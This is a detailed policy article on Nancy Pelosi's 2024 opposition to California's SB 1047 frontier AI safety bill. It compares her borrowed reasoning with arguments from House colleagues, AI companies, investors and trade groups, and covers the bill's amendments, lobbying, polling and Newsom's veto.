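# Nancy Pelosi's Opposition to California's SB 1047 and the Tech Industry's Campaign Against It

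## What SB 1047 required and why Pelosi opposed it

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to test them for catastrophic risks and take reasonable care to prevent disasters. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. The legislature passed it in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it on 29 September. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, who represents San Francisco in Congress.

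Pelosi announced her opposition on 16 August 2024. A day earlier, eight other House Democrats from California had sent Newsom a letter asking him to veto the bill. Pelosi did not sign it, but later accounts sometimes confuse the letter with her statement. Her statement was brief, and she referred readers to other people's letters and articles for most of her reasons, so her case makes sense only when read with those documents and the bill itself.

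### The bill in its final form

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models," those whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost over $100 million at cloud computing prices. It also applied to companies that trained a covered model further (fine-tuning), but only if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. A startup that built a product on someone else's model therefore had no duties as a developer unless its fine-tuning met both thresholds. From 2027 a state agency could reset the computing thresholds, but the dollar figures changed only with inflation. Wiener's office said covered models would be substantially more powerful than any then in existence, according to *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*, a San Francisco Chronicle report carried by Government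 Technology.

The bill's duties all depended on its definition of "critical harm", which covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. It also covered harm on that scale from a model acting with little human supervision, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime, and other grave harms of comparable severity. The definition excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The bill did not address deepfakes, discrimination or job losses, an omission its critics emphasized.

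Before training, a developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build the capability to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test whether the model, or versions that others might make from it, posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and send one to the state attorney general. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could reasonably cause a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests, and put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model. Developers had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2026, have an outside auditor check their compliance every year.

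The legal standard was reasonable care, the ordinary negligence test of what a reasonable person would have done in the same position. A court would have considered the quality of the protocol, whether the developer followed it, how rigorously the developer investigated the risks, and how its precautions compared with those of rivals building similar models, with no single factor being decisive. The standard was flexible but not very predictable, since neither a disaster nor a completed protocol would by itself have determined whether a developer was liable.

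Opponents called the shutdown requirement a "kill switch". In the final text, a "full shutdown" meant stopping the training of a covered model, and stopping the model and its derivatives where these were "controlled by a developer". Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run or change them. The requirement did not cover copies on other people's machines, because the developer does not control them. Separately, operators of very large computing clusters had to be able to cut off customers who were using enough computing power to train a covered model.

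The attorney general was the main enforcer and could seek civil penalties when a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Penalties were capped at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, those caps would be about $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also ask a court for damages and injunctions.

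Two parts of the bill had support even among its opponents. One barred developers from silencing or punishing employees, contractors and unpaid advisers who took safety concerns to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner. The other set up a consortium to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research that would be established within the University of California if possible. CalCompute depended on money that the legislature had not yet appropriated.

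### What changed in August

The bill was introduced on 7 February and passed the Senate 32–1 on 21 May, according to LegiPlex, a site that tracks legislation. Two Assembly committees then approved it, 8–0 in June and 9–1 in July. The Appropriations Committee passed it 11–3 on 15 August, but only with a long list of amendments, some of them from the San Francisco AI company Anthropic. The amended text followed on 19 August, and a few more changes on 22 August. The Assembly passed the bill 48–16 on 28 August, the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 30–9 the next day, and the bill went to Newsom on 9 September. Some early reports give interim Assembly counts, including 41–9 in Fortune (2024) and 41–16 in KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’*.

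*SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, by Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, describes the mid-August changes. They removed the Frontier Model Division, a new regulator that earlier drafts would have created, and gave its main tasks to an existing agency under a nine-member board. They also removed the penalty of perjury for false safety certifications, which Garry Tan, the head of the startup incubator Y Combinator, and others had cited to argue that the bill could put developers in jail. The amendments also eliminated civil penalties for violations that neither caused harm nor imminently threatened it. KQED slightly overstated this change when it reported that the attorney general could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe, since an imminent threat was still enough.

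The legal standard changed from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care", on the ground that nobody can foresee everything a model might do. The $10 million floor for fine-tuning became permanent. Wiener also dropped a rule on uniform pricing and clarified that a developer was responsible only for harms that its own model had caused or materially enabled. Another change tightened the bill by requiring developers to publish their safety protocols, which the earlier text had required them to send to the regulator.

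Pelosi cited an article of 6 August, a letter of 7 August, and the delegation letter of 15 August, which its signers sent before the committee voted that day. All three dealt with the bill's earlier text, which Wiener had already agreed to rewrite by the time she published her statement.

### Pelosi's statement of 16 August

Pelosi's press release, *Pelosi Statement in Opposition to California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), begins with Congress's work on AI. She credited President Biden with taking the lead on AI and recalled that both houses had brought in academics, entrepreneurs and nonprofit leaders early on. She wrote that the review was coming down to "if and what standards and guardrails" Congress should legislate, so by her own account Congress had not yet settled in August 2024 whether to set standards at all. That work continued in the House's Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence,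 whose co-chairs, Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, were both Californians.

Pelosi wrote that many in Congress thought SB 1047 "well-intentioned but ill informed". She cited Zoe Lofgren of San Jose, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, who had sent Wiener her concerns. She also cited Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, two Silicon Valley Democrats who had signed the delegation letter. Pelosi said she wanted California to lead in AI while protecting consumers, data and intellectual property, and that the bill was "more harmful than helpful" to that end. This was an odd standard to apply, because SB 1047 dealt with weapons, attacks on infrastructure and models that run out of control, not consumer privacy or copyright. She did not discuss whether those dangers were real.

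Pelosi recommended Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, and Li's Fortune article against the bill, as guides to "a better path." Her sentence about Li closely resembles one in the California Chamber of Commerce's 7 August post, *‘Godmother of AI’ Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation*. A staff member may have worked from that post, but the similarity doesn't prove it, because Fortune's own note on Li also says she is "widely credited" as the "Godmother of AI," and the warning about unintended consequences is Li's.

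Pelosi closed by calling for small entrepreneurs and academia, "not Big Tech", to dominate the field, as Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024) also reported. She did not explain how SB 1047 would have helped Big Tech or mention CalCompute, the one part of the bill designed to give academics more computing power.

Pelosi does not criticise any provision of the bill in her statement. She doesn't mention the $100 million threshold, the tests, the shutdown requirement or the liability rules, so nearly all the specific objections people attribute to her are Lofgren's or Li's. That doesn't make her opposition insincere, since senior politicians often defer to the colleague whose committee covers the subject.

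Pelosi largely repeated her objections on KQED's radio programme *Forum* on 29 August, the day after the Assembly vote. She argued that California was the birthplace of AI, had the knowledge and the entrepreneurs to get this right, and should not settle for a bill that "does not do the job". She again called the bill as ill-informed as it was well-intentioned. KQED also reported her reply to a suggestion, first published by Politico, that she was attacking Wiener because he might one day run against her daughter for Pelosi's House seat. She said her position had nothing to do with elections.

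It is less clear than most accounts suggest whether Pelosi ever asked Newsom to veto the bill. Fortune (2024), reporting the veto, wrote that she had urged him not to sign, but neither her statement nor her remarks as reported by KQED include that request. When the bill passed, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) wrote that Pelosi had warned about it and that eight members of Congress had asked the governor to veto it. She may have made the request in private. On the public record, she opposed the bill and then welcomed its defeat. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) quotes her thanking Newsom on X and repeating, almost word for word, her earlier line about small entrepreneurs and academia.

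Other attributions are less reliable. Broadband Breakfast's *California Governor Vetoes Bill to Create First-in-Nation AI Safety Measures* includes Pelosi among critics who argued that the bill would "kill California tech", but that phrase is not in her statement. MacKenzie's *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto* reports that after the veto, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote to Pelosi and other members of the delegation, saying they had endorsed the bill's whistleblower protections in "an August letter". Pelosi had not signed such a letter, and her statement does not mention whistleblowers.

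### The reasons she borrowed

Lofgren made the fullest case against the bill in her letter to Wiener of 7 August, which the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published. She asked the legislature to put the bill aside for further study. In the delegation letter of 15 August, Lofgren, Eshoo, Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa went further and asked Newsom to veto the bill, which had not yet reached a final vote. Four days later Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to Robert Rivas, the Speaker of the Assembly. Theirs is the only one of the three House letters to deal with the amended bill, but Pelosi could not have relied on it because her statement was already out. Li's article, *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm* (2024), makes several of the same points as the letters.

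**The science of testing.** Lofgren argued that the standards, benchmarks and evaluations on which the bill depended were badly underdeveloped. No standard test could confirm that a model was capable of causing a critical harm, yet liability under the bill depended on whether it was. She also said the bill forced firms to follow voluntary guidance that did not yet exist, from industry and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. That claim does not match the final text, which required developers only to "consider" such guidance, and Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, disputed it at the time. Her wider point is harder to dismiss, and of all the borrowed objections it held up best after the August amendments. Lofgren and Eshoo granted that the amendments had improved the bill but still called AI safety "fundamentally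 an unsolved technical challenge". A duty of reasonable care can adapt as tests improve, but until they do, a company has to guess what a court will accept.

Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) quotes the eight members' complaint that the bill was "skewed toward addressing extreme misuse scenarios and hypothetical existential risks" while it neglected misinformation and deepfakes. Lofgren also listed discrimination, environmental damage and lost jobs among the neglected harms, and Li complained that the bill did nothing about bias. They described SB 1047 accurately, but their criticism is weaker because California was dealing with those subjects elsewhere. Wiener told KQED that the state legislates on AI issue by issue, and a lawyer interviewed by Roll Call counted 17 other AI bills that Newsom signed, on subjects including deepfakes, data transparency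 and labelling.

Lofgren also cited research that found little evidence of mass-casualty harm from advanced models. But that evidence came from existing systems, and the bill was aimed mostly at larger ones not yet built. Lofgren and Eshoo had a better argument about weapons. They wrote that the way to stop a biological or nuclear attack is to control the physical materials and tools through federal rules. A California law could do little, because a developer in another state could publish the same model and Californians could download it.

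The House members and Li agreed most closely on open-weight models. Lofgren wrote that small companies had advanced models to work with because bigger companies gave theirs away, and that the original developers would stop releasing models if they were liable for what strangers did with them. The delegation letter called it unreasonable to expect developers to control completely what end users do. Li said that no developer, least of all a "budding" one, could predict every use of a model.

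In *Dear Fei-Fei*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied to Li at the time that the final bill required only reasonable safeguards against a few severe harms, not complete control or perfect foresight. Still, part of the objection holds. A developer that published its weights remained responsible for taking reasonable care over copies it could no longer recall, and could be liable if one of them materially enabled a catastrophe. A cautious legal department might well have advised against publishing. Lofgren could also cite a July 2024 federal report that had recommended monitoring open-weight models without restricting them for the time being.

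The "kill switch" argument is much weaker. Lofgren wrote that no entrepreneur would build on a system if the developer "could pull the plug at any time", and Li worried that programs people had downloaded would be deleted. The final shutdown requirement covered only models the developer controlled, not downloaded copies, and a company that offers a model only through its own servers can already switch it off.

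In their August letter to Rivas, Lofgren and Eshoo gave the reasoning that Pelosi's closing line left out. They argued that if the bill discouraged open releases, small firms would lose access to advanced models and large companies would gain more control of the field. The bill's sponsors had offered reassurance that only a few big firms would have to comply, but Lofgren and Eshoo argued that those firms would learn to shape the law for their own protection. This is a coherent case against SB 1047 on behalf of small companies, but it rests on a prediction about how a handful of rich developers would react, since the bill placed no obligations on the small companies themselves.

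Li made a similar argument for academia, saying that students and researchers depend on open-weight models and that the bill would deal academic AI "a death knell". She conceded that university models fell below the threshold, but worried that they would cross it if government investment in academic AI grew as she hoped. A university would have needed to spend over $100 million on a single training run to cross it. Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI scientist, disagreed with her in Fortune on 15 August, while expressing "enormous respect" for her work (Bengio, 2024). Pelosi's statement the next day mentions Li but not Bengio.

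Lofgren saw a real risk that companies would incorporate elsewhere or withhold their models from California. She cited Meta, which had recently declined to release advanced multimodal models (systems that handle images as well as text) in Europe because of the rules there. Meta had held back a product but had not moved its headquarters, so the example supports only her concern about withheld models. Lofgren and Eshoo later raised competition with China, arguing that America's lead in AI was not guaranteed and that careless regulation could damage it.

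Lofgren and Eshoo still supported parts of the bill. Lofgren told Wiener that she supported CalCompute and the whistleblower protections. She and Eshoo repeated this to Rivas, though they noted that CalCompute's funding was unclear, and they also praised the new public reporting requirements.

**Deference to Congress.** Lofgren and Eshoo recalled that they had often defended California laws, such as those on privacy and clean air, against federal preemption, the rule that a valid federal law can override a state one. But they wrote that the federal interest in AI was substantial enough that states should defer, especially because only the federal government could negotiate with other countries. After the veto, Lofgren said again that the issue "should be handled at the federal level", in the committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024). However, there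 was no federal AI safety law to defer to, and SB 1047 already gave way wherever federal law preempted it.

Pelosi did not quite make this argument herself. She described Congress's work at length but never wrote that California should stand aside for it, and she said she wanted the state to lead. She had also been happy for California to lead in September 2018, when she appeared with Wiener in San Francisco to support his bill on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. She praised him for taking up a "big cause for the American people" (Pelosi, 2018, *Pelosi Remarks at Press Conference in Support of California Senate Bill*).

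## What the companies, investors and trade groups argued

The industry's campaign against SB 1047 was about two months old when Pelosi spoke. Y Combinator and Meta wrote to Sacramento in June, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz followed at the start of August. OpenAI and a coalition that included the trade group Chamber of Progress sent their letters after the mid-August amendments. The early letters object repeatedly to particular clauses, many of which Wiener then changed. The later ones mostly concern who should regulate AI and at what stage, questions that redrafting the bill could not have settled.

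### The founders' letter and the jail claim

Y Combinator published its letter on 21 June. More than 140 AI startup founders signed it, according to Politico's *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024). Luther Lowe, the incubator's head of public policy, said the letter came together in under 48 hours and called it the voice of "Little Tech". Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* (2024) reported that the founders wanted responsibility for misuse to rest "with those who abuse these tools, not with the developers who create them". They thought the shutdown requirement would damage open-source AI. Y Combinator also warned that losing even a few AI startups to other states could hurt California's budget, which was in deficit and relied on capital gains tax, according to Geek News Central's *Little Tech Brings a Big Flex to Sacramento*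 (2024).

The most widespread claim was that developers could go to prison. At that point, the bill required developers to certify their compliance every year under penalty of perjury, and the founders concluded that they "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Chamber of Progress made a similar argument on its campaign page, *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, and added that perjury carries up to four years in prison in California.

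Wiener (2024) replied on 1 July in an open letter to Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz, calling the founders' claim categorically false and a scare tactic. He wrote that perjury means knowingly lying under oath, so it would not cover an honest mistake, a wrong prediction about a model or a harm that the model later causes. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) confirms his reading of the law and notes that prosecutors rarely charge perjury because intent is hard to prove.

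The founders also feared that companies outside California would escape the bill. Wiener answered that it applied to anyone doing business in the state, as California's privacy law does. They feared new liability, and he pointed out that injured people could already sue developers of any size under ordinary tort law. But he also told them that the attorney general could sue only if a catastrophe followed. That was too reassuring, because until August the bill still allowed penalties for violations that had harmed nobody, so founders had some reason in July to distrust his summary of the liability rules.

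### Meta, Google and the fate of open-weight models

Meta had a more direct stake because it gives away its Llama models, which had been downloaded more than 300 million times by August 2024, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*. Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, sent Wiener a five-page letter in June. In the extracts in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, Sherman complains that Wiener was "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", because industry and governments were still working out which safety tests to use. His other main complaint is that Wiener was placing "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", which would discourage open releases and remove one of the main ways small firms compete.

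Wiener responded that the bill didn't cover startups or ban open sourcing. Both statements were true, but neither addressed Sherman's second point, about what Meta would stop doing and what startups would lose as a result.

In July, an independent journalist developed this argument in more detail in Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*. Meta's largest model at the time, Llama 3.1 405B, had taken 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, less than half the bill's threshold, but its successor might well exceed it. Meta trains its models to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks or bombs, but anyone who downloads a model can train it to stop refusing. If someone then used the altered model in a major attack, Meta might persuade a court that the model's benefits, such as finding security flaws, had made the risk reasonable, but it could not be sure of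 this. The article compares this to asking truck makers to certify that nobody will turn a truck into a bomb.

The comparison goes too far, since even the July text required only "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risks. But the August amendments did not resolve the concern behind it. Brookings reports that people can strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, so a jury could well decide that releasing a dangerous model without restrictions was careless. Brookings adds that existing tort law may already lead to the same result, in which case SB 1047 would have changed less than Meta feared.

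Meta's people presented their objections as concern for others. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist, wrote that "Meta will be fine, but AI start-ups will just die" (quoted in Lovely, 2024, *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*). But Meta also had its own reasons to keep publishing its models. Mark Zuckerberg wrote that July that the company had saved billions of dollars by releasing its server and data-center designs, because suppliers had standardized on them.

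Press coverage of Google's letter focuses largely on one line, which The Markup reports as a warning that the bill would make "California one of the world’s least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment". This is a prediction about business conditions, and it is hard to test without the reasoning behind it. *Explainer-Big Tech wants AI to be regulated*, an article on an investor site, attributes a very similar warning to Meta. The Markup also noticed that Google, Meta and Microsoft all wrote at length but said little about the whistleblower protections. Microsoft was officially neutral, though one of its lobbyists told Lovely that it would prefer a national law.

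### Andreessen Horowitz's legal case

No opponent went into more legal detail than Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which answered Wiener on 2 August in a 14-page letter from its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy. The legislature later fixed several of the problems he raised. The firm, often called a16z, had investments in nearly 100 AI developers. It had been less careful with the facts in its public campaign than in the letter. Lovely, in *Lies and deception*, cites its claim that developers would have to prove their models "can’t possibly be used" for dangerous purposes, although the bill explicitly stated that reasonable assurance did not mean certainty.

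His argument about perjury was better than the founders'. He wrote that company officers would have to swear to the size of risks nobody could measure, and that their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable danger, which would make the certificates useless. The August amendments removed the perjury penalty. He also complained that the bill never explained "reasonable assurance", and Wiener replaced it with "reasonable care", a standard with centuries of case law behind it.

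Ramaswamy was also right about the shutdown requirement. Wiener had written in July that a recent amendment made it "crystal clear" that the requirement did not apply to models outside the developer's possession. Ramaswamy pointed out that the words "controlled by a developer" qualified only derivative models, not the original covered model. Brookings agrees that the wording could have caused confusion, and the final amendments added the missing qualification. The amendments did not address his other objection, that hackers could exploit a shutdown mechanism as easily as regulators could use it.

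His argument about startups was weaker. He called the $100 million threshold "largely meaningless" because many AI startups had raised more than that to pay for training. But the threshold applied to the cost of training one model, and a startup can raise $100 million without spending it all on a single training run. He also claimed that the bill covered fine-tuning "regardless of training costs", and warned that at least three models already exceeded 3 × 10^25 operations. That was the threshold for fine-tuning a covered model, and his three examples (Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4) reached it only if one counted all of their original training. The $10 million floor for fine-tuning dealt with most of the rest of this objection.

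Ramaswamy predicted that falling computing costs would soon bring many startups under the law. Understanding AI explains that lower costs have the opposite effect under the dollar threshold, because they let a company train a more powerful model for less than $100 million. The article says the bill might even end up ineffective.

He argued that contracts govern most software use and limit negligence claims for purely financial losses. That is a fair correction to Wiener's claim that developers already faced broad liability, but it has little bearing on the harms SB 1047 addressed. The victims of a biological weapon, for example, would have no contract with the developer, and their losses would not be purely financial.

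The amendments could not resolve the constitutional arguments against the bill. Under the dormant Commerce Clause doctrine, a state may not burden trade between states far out of proportion to the local benefit. Ramaswamy called the burdens of SB 1047 "tremendous" and the benefits "essentially nil", since federal law already made it a crime to build biological weapons or launch large cyberattacks. Those laws punish attackers but do not require anyone to test a model beforehand. He relied on a 2023 Supreme Court case about pork in which most of the justices endorsed this balancing test, but California won that case. He also argued that state law stops at the state border, so developers could avoid the bill by leaving California. The two arguments are hard to reconcile, because a law that companies can avoid by moving to another state places little burden on the rest of the country.

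### OpenAI's case for federal rules

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, set out the company's position in a letter to Wiener on 21 August, two days after the bill was amended (OpenAI, 2024). He wrote that OpenAI supported the bill's aim of making frontier models safe, but most of his argument was about who should pursue it.

He first argued that biological, chemical and nuclear risks are national security matters for federal bodies with the relevant expertise, such as the National Security Council, the intelligence agencies and the new US AI Safety Institute. He said such experts are scarce, and that states competing for them would leave everyone with less expertise. He also argued that a "patchwork of state laws" would slow innovation, while one federal framework would help the United States stay ahead of China and shape global standards. In his view, decisions about open and closed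 models also involve export controls and investment rules, which states do not run. He warned that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. He saw a narrower role for states, in areas such as bias in hiring, deepfakes, and building data centers and power plants.

The argument about expertise is serious, since a state attorney general's office is an odd place to judge whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. But Kwon offered little as an alternative to the bill. He wrote that members of Congress had presented bills to regulate frontier models, but the three he named would support the AI Safety Institute, widen access to research computing and fund AI education. As he described them, none would require a company like OpenAI to test anything. In his letter, which was addressed to a state senator, he called for federal policies "rather than state ones" but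 did not ask Congress to preempt state AI laws.

Wiener replied that OpenAI was arguing for leaving the issue to Congress "instead of criticizing what the bill actually does", according to IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*. He agreed that Congress would ideally handle it, but he had told founders in July that he had no confidence it would. The Republican platform promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, one of the federal efforts Kwon cited.

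### The coalition letter: development or misuse

A week later, on 28 August, eight groups asked Newsom for a veto. Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) lists the signatories, including the Bay Area Council, the startup group Engine and two free-market think tanks, R Street and TechFreedom. NetChoice (2024), another signatory, published the full letter. In it, the groups granted that the amendments were made in good faith but maintained that the bill still had the same basic fault, which was that it "regulates model development instead of misuse". They wanted laws that hold the bad actors themselves responsible.

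The law treats most general-purpose tools this way, and of the objections to SB 1047, this one depends least on the details of the text. It works less well for the harms the bill was meant to prevent. Prosecuting someone after a mass-casualty attack doesn't help the victims, and the threat of punishment may not deter a person willing to release a pathogen.

The coalition also called the harms "entirely theoretical" because nobody had used a foundation model to cause mass casualties. It cited research concluding that language models cannot acquire new skills on their own and so pose no existential threat. That research is about models acting by themselves, but the harm the letter had just quoted from the bill was the creation or use of a weapon.

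The signatories made a more practical complaint about the $100 million threshold, which depended on average market prices for cloud computing. Large customers negotiate private discounts, so the average is hard to know, and a company near the threshold could have had trouble working out whether the law applied to it. The signatories also regretted that CalCompute had been reduced to a feasibility study.

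### Lobbying

Meta and Google together spent nearly $800,000 lobbying in California from January through June 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills*. That total covered SB 1047 and dozens of other policies, so it does not show what either company spent on this bill. It also leaves out spending from July onward, when much of the fight over the bill took place.

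Access to Newsom became more important once the bill had passed. Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney to lobby him, The American Prospect reported, citing Fast Company. Kinney is a friend of Newsom's whose birthday dinner at the French Laundry restaurant embarrassed the governor during the pandemic. Y Combinator, which had never formally lobbied in California, hired a lobbyist who was also close to Newsom. Both investors said they spoke for "Little Tech," but both held stakes in OpenAI, and Andreessen Horowitz co-founder Marc Andreessen sat on Meta's board.

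Y Combinator's organizing may have had more effect than paid lobbying. Bloomberg's *Startups Get Their Own DC Advocate With Y Combinator’s Luther Lowe* (2024) describes how Lowe went through the incubator's list of companies and asked those the bill might affect to write to the Assembly Judiciary Committee. He invited every AI founder in Wiener's district to a meeting in late July, where Wiener also spoke, and more than 100 came. Lowe then sent a report of the discussion around Sacramento. On 26 September Garry Tan wrote to Newsom asking for a veto, and Newsom vetoed the bill three days later. "I like to think we had a big impact," Lowe said afterwards. Bloomberg notes that the veto message raised some of the founders' concerns, including the bill's lack of flexibility, though many other opponents had also raised them. Newsom said before the veto that on a bill like this "it depends on who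 the last person on the call was" and how persuasive they were.

### The polls

The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, told legislators in its *Floor Alert* (2024) that "no amount of fine-tuning" could repair it. Just before the final votes, the Chamber publicized a poll by the firm Bold Decision, which had questioned over 1,000 California voters between 9 and 12 August. The poll found 28 percent in support of the bill, 46 percent opposed and 26 percent neutral.

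The question, which The American Prospect obtained, said the bill would create a state agency "to determine how AI models can be developed". It also said that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars if they didn't carry out "orders from state bureaucrats", and that some people thought such rules would push companies and jobs out of California. It gave no argument for the bill and did not mention safety. The startup claim was misleading because the bill's cost thresholds excluded almost all startups. Wiener said the question described "a made-up bill no one is authoring".

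Supporters also had polls. One commissioned by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund in May found 77 percent in favor. The AI Policy Institute, a group that favors regulation, found 59 percent support in July, 65 percent in early August and 70 percent later that month. Its latest question described safety tests, and liability for companies that caused a catastrophe without taking appropriate precautions. That wording was much closer to the bill, but it was also easy to agree with. The results probably show that Californians liked the idea of testing powerful AI and disliked the idea of bureaucrats fining startups, but they are weak evidence of what voters would have thought of the actual text.

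### Anthropic and Musk

The AI companies ended up divided over the bill. Anthropic was skeptical at first, and in June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that such regulation was coming too early, according to Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*. The company then offered to support the bill if Wiener changed it. Above all, it wanted the state to hold a developer liable if a poor safety plan contributed to a catastrophe, rather than police safety practices before any harm occurred. Lovely reports that Wiener was reluctant to go that far, and that some safety researchers at a leading AI company were annoyed with Anthropic for asking.

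Anthropic got much of what it wanted, and Brookings judges that the change to enforcement significantly weakened the bill. The company then wrote that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", just short of an endorsement, though it still found some provisions concerning or ambiguous. Despite these reservations, Anthropic, a leading developer, expected to be subject to the law and thought it could comply.

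Elon Musk, whose company xAI was building its own large models, went further and endorsed the bill on 26 August. He had warned about the dangers of AI for at least a decade. A few days before the endorsement, he had discussed the bill with Dan Hendrycks, an xAI safety adviser who directed the Center for AI Safety and had helped draft the bill. More than a hundred researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic also backed SB 1047, although three of those four companies opposed it.

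## Where Pelosi's arguments match the industry's and where they differ

The one argument Pelosi shared with all the main industry opponents was that SB 1047 would hurt innovation. The table compares her statement of 16 August 2024 with Lofgren's letter of 7 August, the delegation letter of 15 August, Lofgren and Eshoo's letter of 19 August, and the positions of OpenAI, Meta, Google, Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator and Chamber of Progress.

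| Argument | Pelosi's statement | House letters | Six industry opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost innovation or departing companies | Yes on innovation, citing Li; nothing on companies leaving | All three | All six |
| Federal instead of state rules | No; she wanted California to set a national model | Lofgren and Eshoo, 19 August | OpenAI, Meta and Google; Andreessen Horowitz raised constitutional limits on state law |
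| Harm to open-weight models and small firms | Partly; she favored small entrepreneurs but did not mention open-weight models | All three | Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator |
| Unready standards | No | All three | Meta and Andreessen Horowitz |
| Hypothetical risks | No | All three | Chamber of Progress; OpenAI treated the risks as serious |
| National security and China | No | Lofgren and Eshoo, 19 August | OpenAI |
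| Developer liability | No | Lofgren and the delegation letter | All but OpenAI |

Pelosi's own statement contains only two of the industry's seven arguments, and she took one of those, about innovation, from Li. Most of the overlap comes from the people she recommended. A reader who followed her references would have found much of the industry's case, but not OpenAI's main argument, that states should defer to Congress. Lofgren and Eshoo did not make that argument until three days after Pelosi's statement.

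The opponents also disagreed among themselves. ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models*, an Associated Press report, describes OpenAI, Google and Meta together as arguing that safety rules should come from the federal government and that the bill targeted developers instead of people who misuse AI. Kwon's letter for OpenAI makes the first argument but not the second. Lofgren thought the risk of mass-casualty weapons was too hypothetical to base the bill on, while Kwon thought it serious enough to need the national security agencies, and Pelosi did not mention weapons.

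### Who cited whom

Meta and Y Combinator wrote their letters in June, and Andreessen Horowitz followed on 2 August, five days before Lofgren. Industry opposition began even earlier. Transformer's *Wiener* reports that partners at Andreessen Horowitz and the AI Alliance, a group backed by Meta and IBM, opposed the bill before Wiener added the $100 million threshold.

Some of Lofgren's points had already appeared in industry letters, including Meta's complaint about missing standards and its warning about open releases. Her own letter (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024) cites a Stanford paper, a federal report on open-weight models, a Google research post and a news story about Meta in Europe, but none of those industry letters. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) told Rivas that their staff talked constantly with academics, civil society groups, companies of all sizes, open-source developers and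 venture capitalists. They could have heard the arguments from many sources, and the letters don't show which.

The companies' use of the politicians' statements is much easier to trace. On 21 August, OpenAI quoted Lofgren calling technology California's economic engine and warning that companies might incorporate elsewhere. Kwon then wrote that Pelosi and members of the delegation had warned of unintended consequences that could "stifle innovation and harm the U.S. AI ecosystem", and that they had taken the rare step of encouraging a veto.

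Kwon got both points slightly wrong. Pelosi had not signed the letter that asked for the veto. The warning was Li's, and Pelosi had credited it to her in nearly the same words. OpenAI presented it as the view of a former Speaker and her colleagues, which gave it considerably more political weight.

The trade groups relied more on the delegation letter. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024) reproduces the coalition's letter of 27 August, which quotes the eight members' argument that it is unreasonable to expect developers to control their users. The letter doesn't mention Pelosi. She had given the groups no detailed objection to quote, but Chamber of Progress still named her the next day in a press release, as part of the growing opposition to the bill.

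### Pelosi's record on state technology law

Pelosi and OpenAI differed most over who should write the rules. She wanted California to produce legislation that would be a "model for the nation", Silicon Republic reported, and she pointed to the many other AI proposals before the legislature, according to The Voice of San Francisco. OpenAI's Kwon wanted the federal government to be the main regulator of AI, as he said it is for the telephone and the internet.

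On this question, Pelosi was closer to Wiener. In a February 2024 Semafor interview, *California leads in U.S. efforts to rein in AI*, Wiener said California's size and role in technology let it set a standard for other states and, he hoped, eventually for the federal government.

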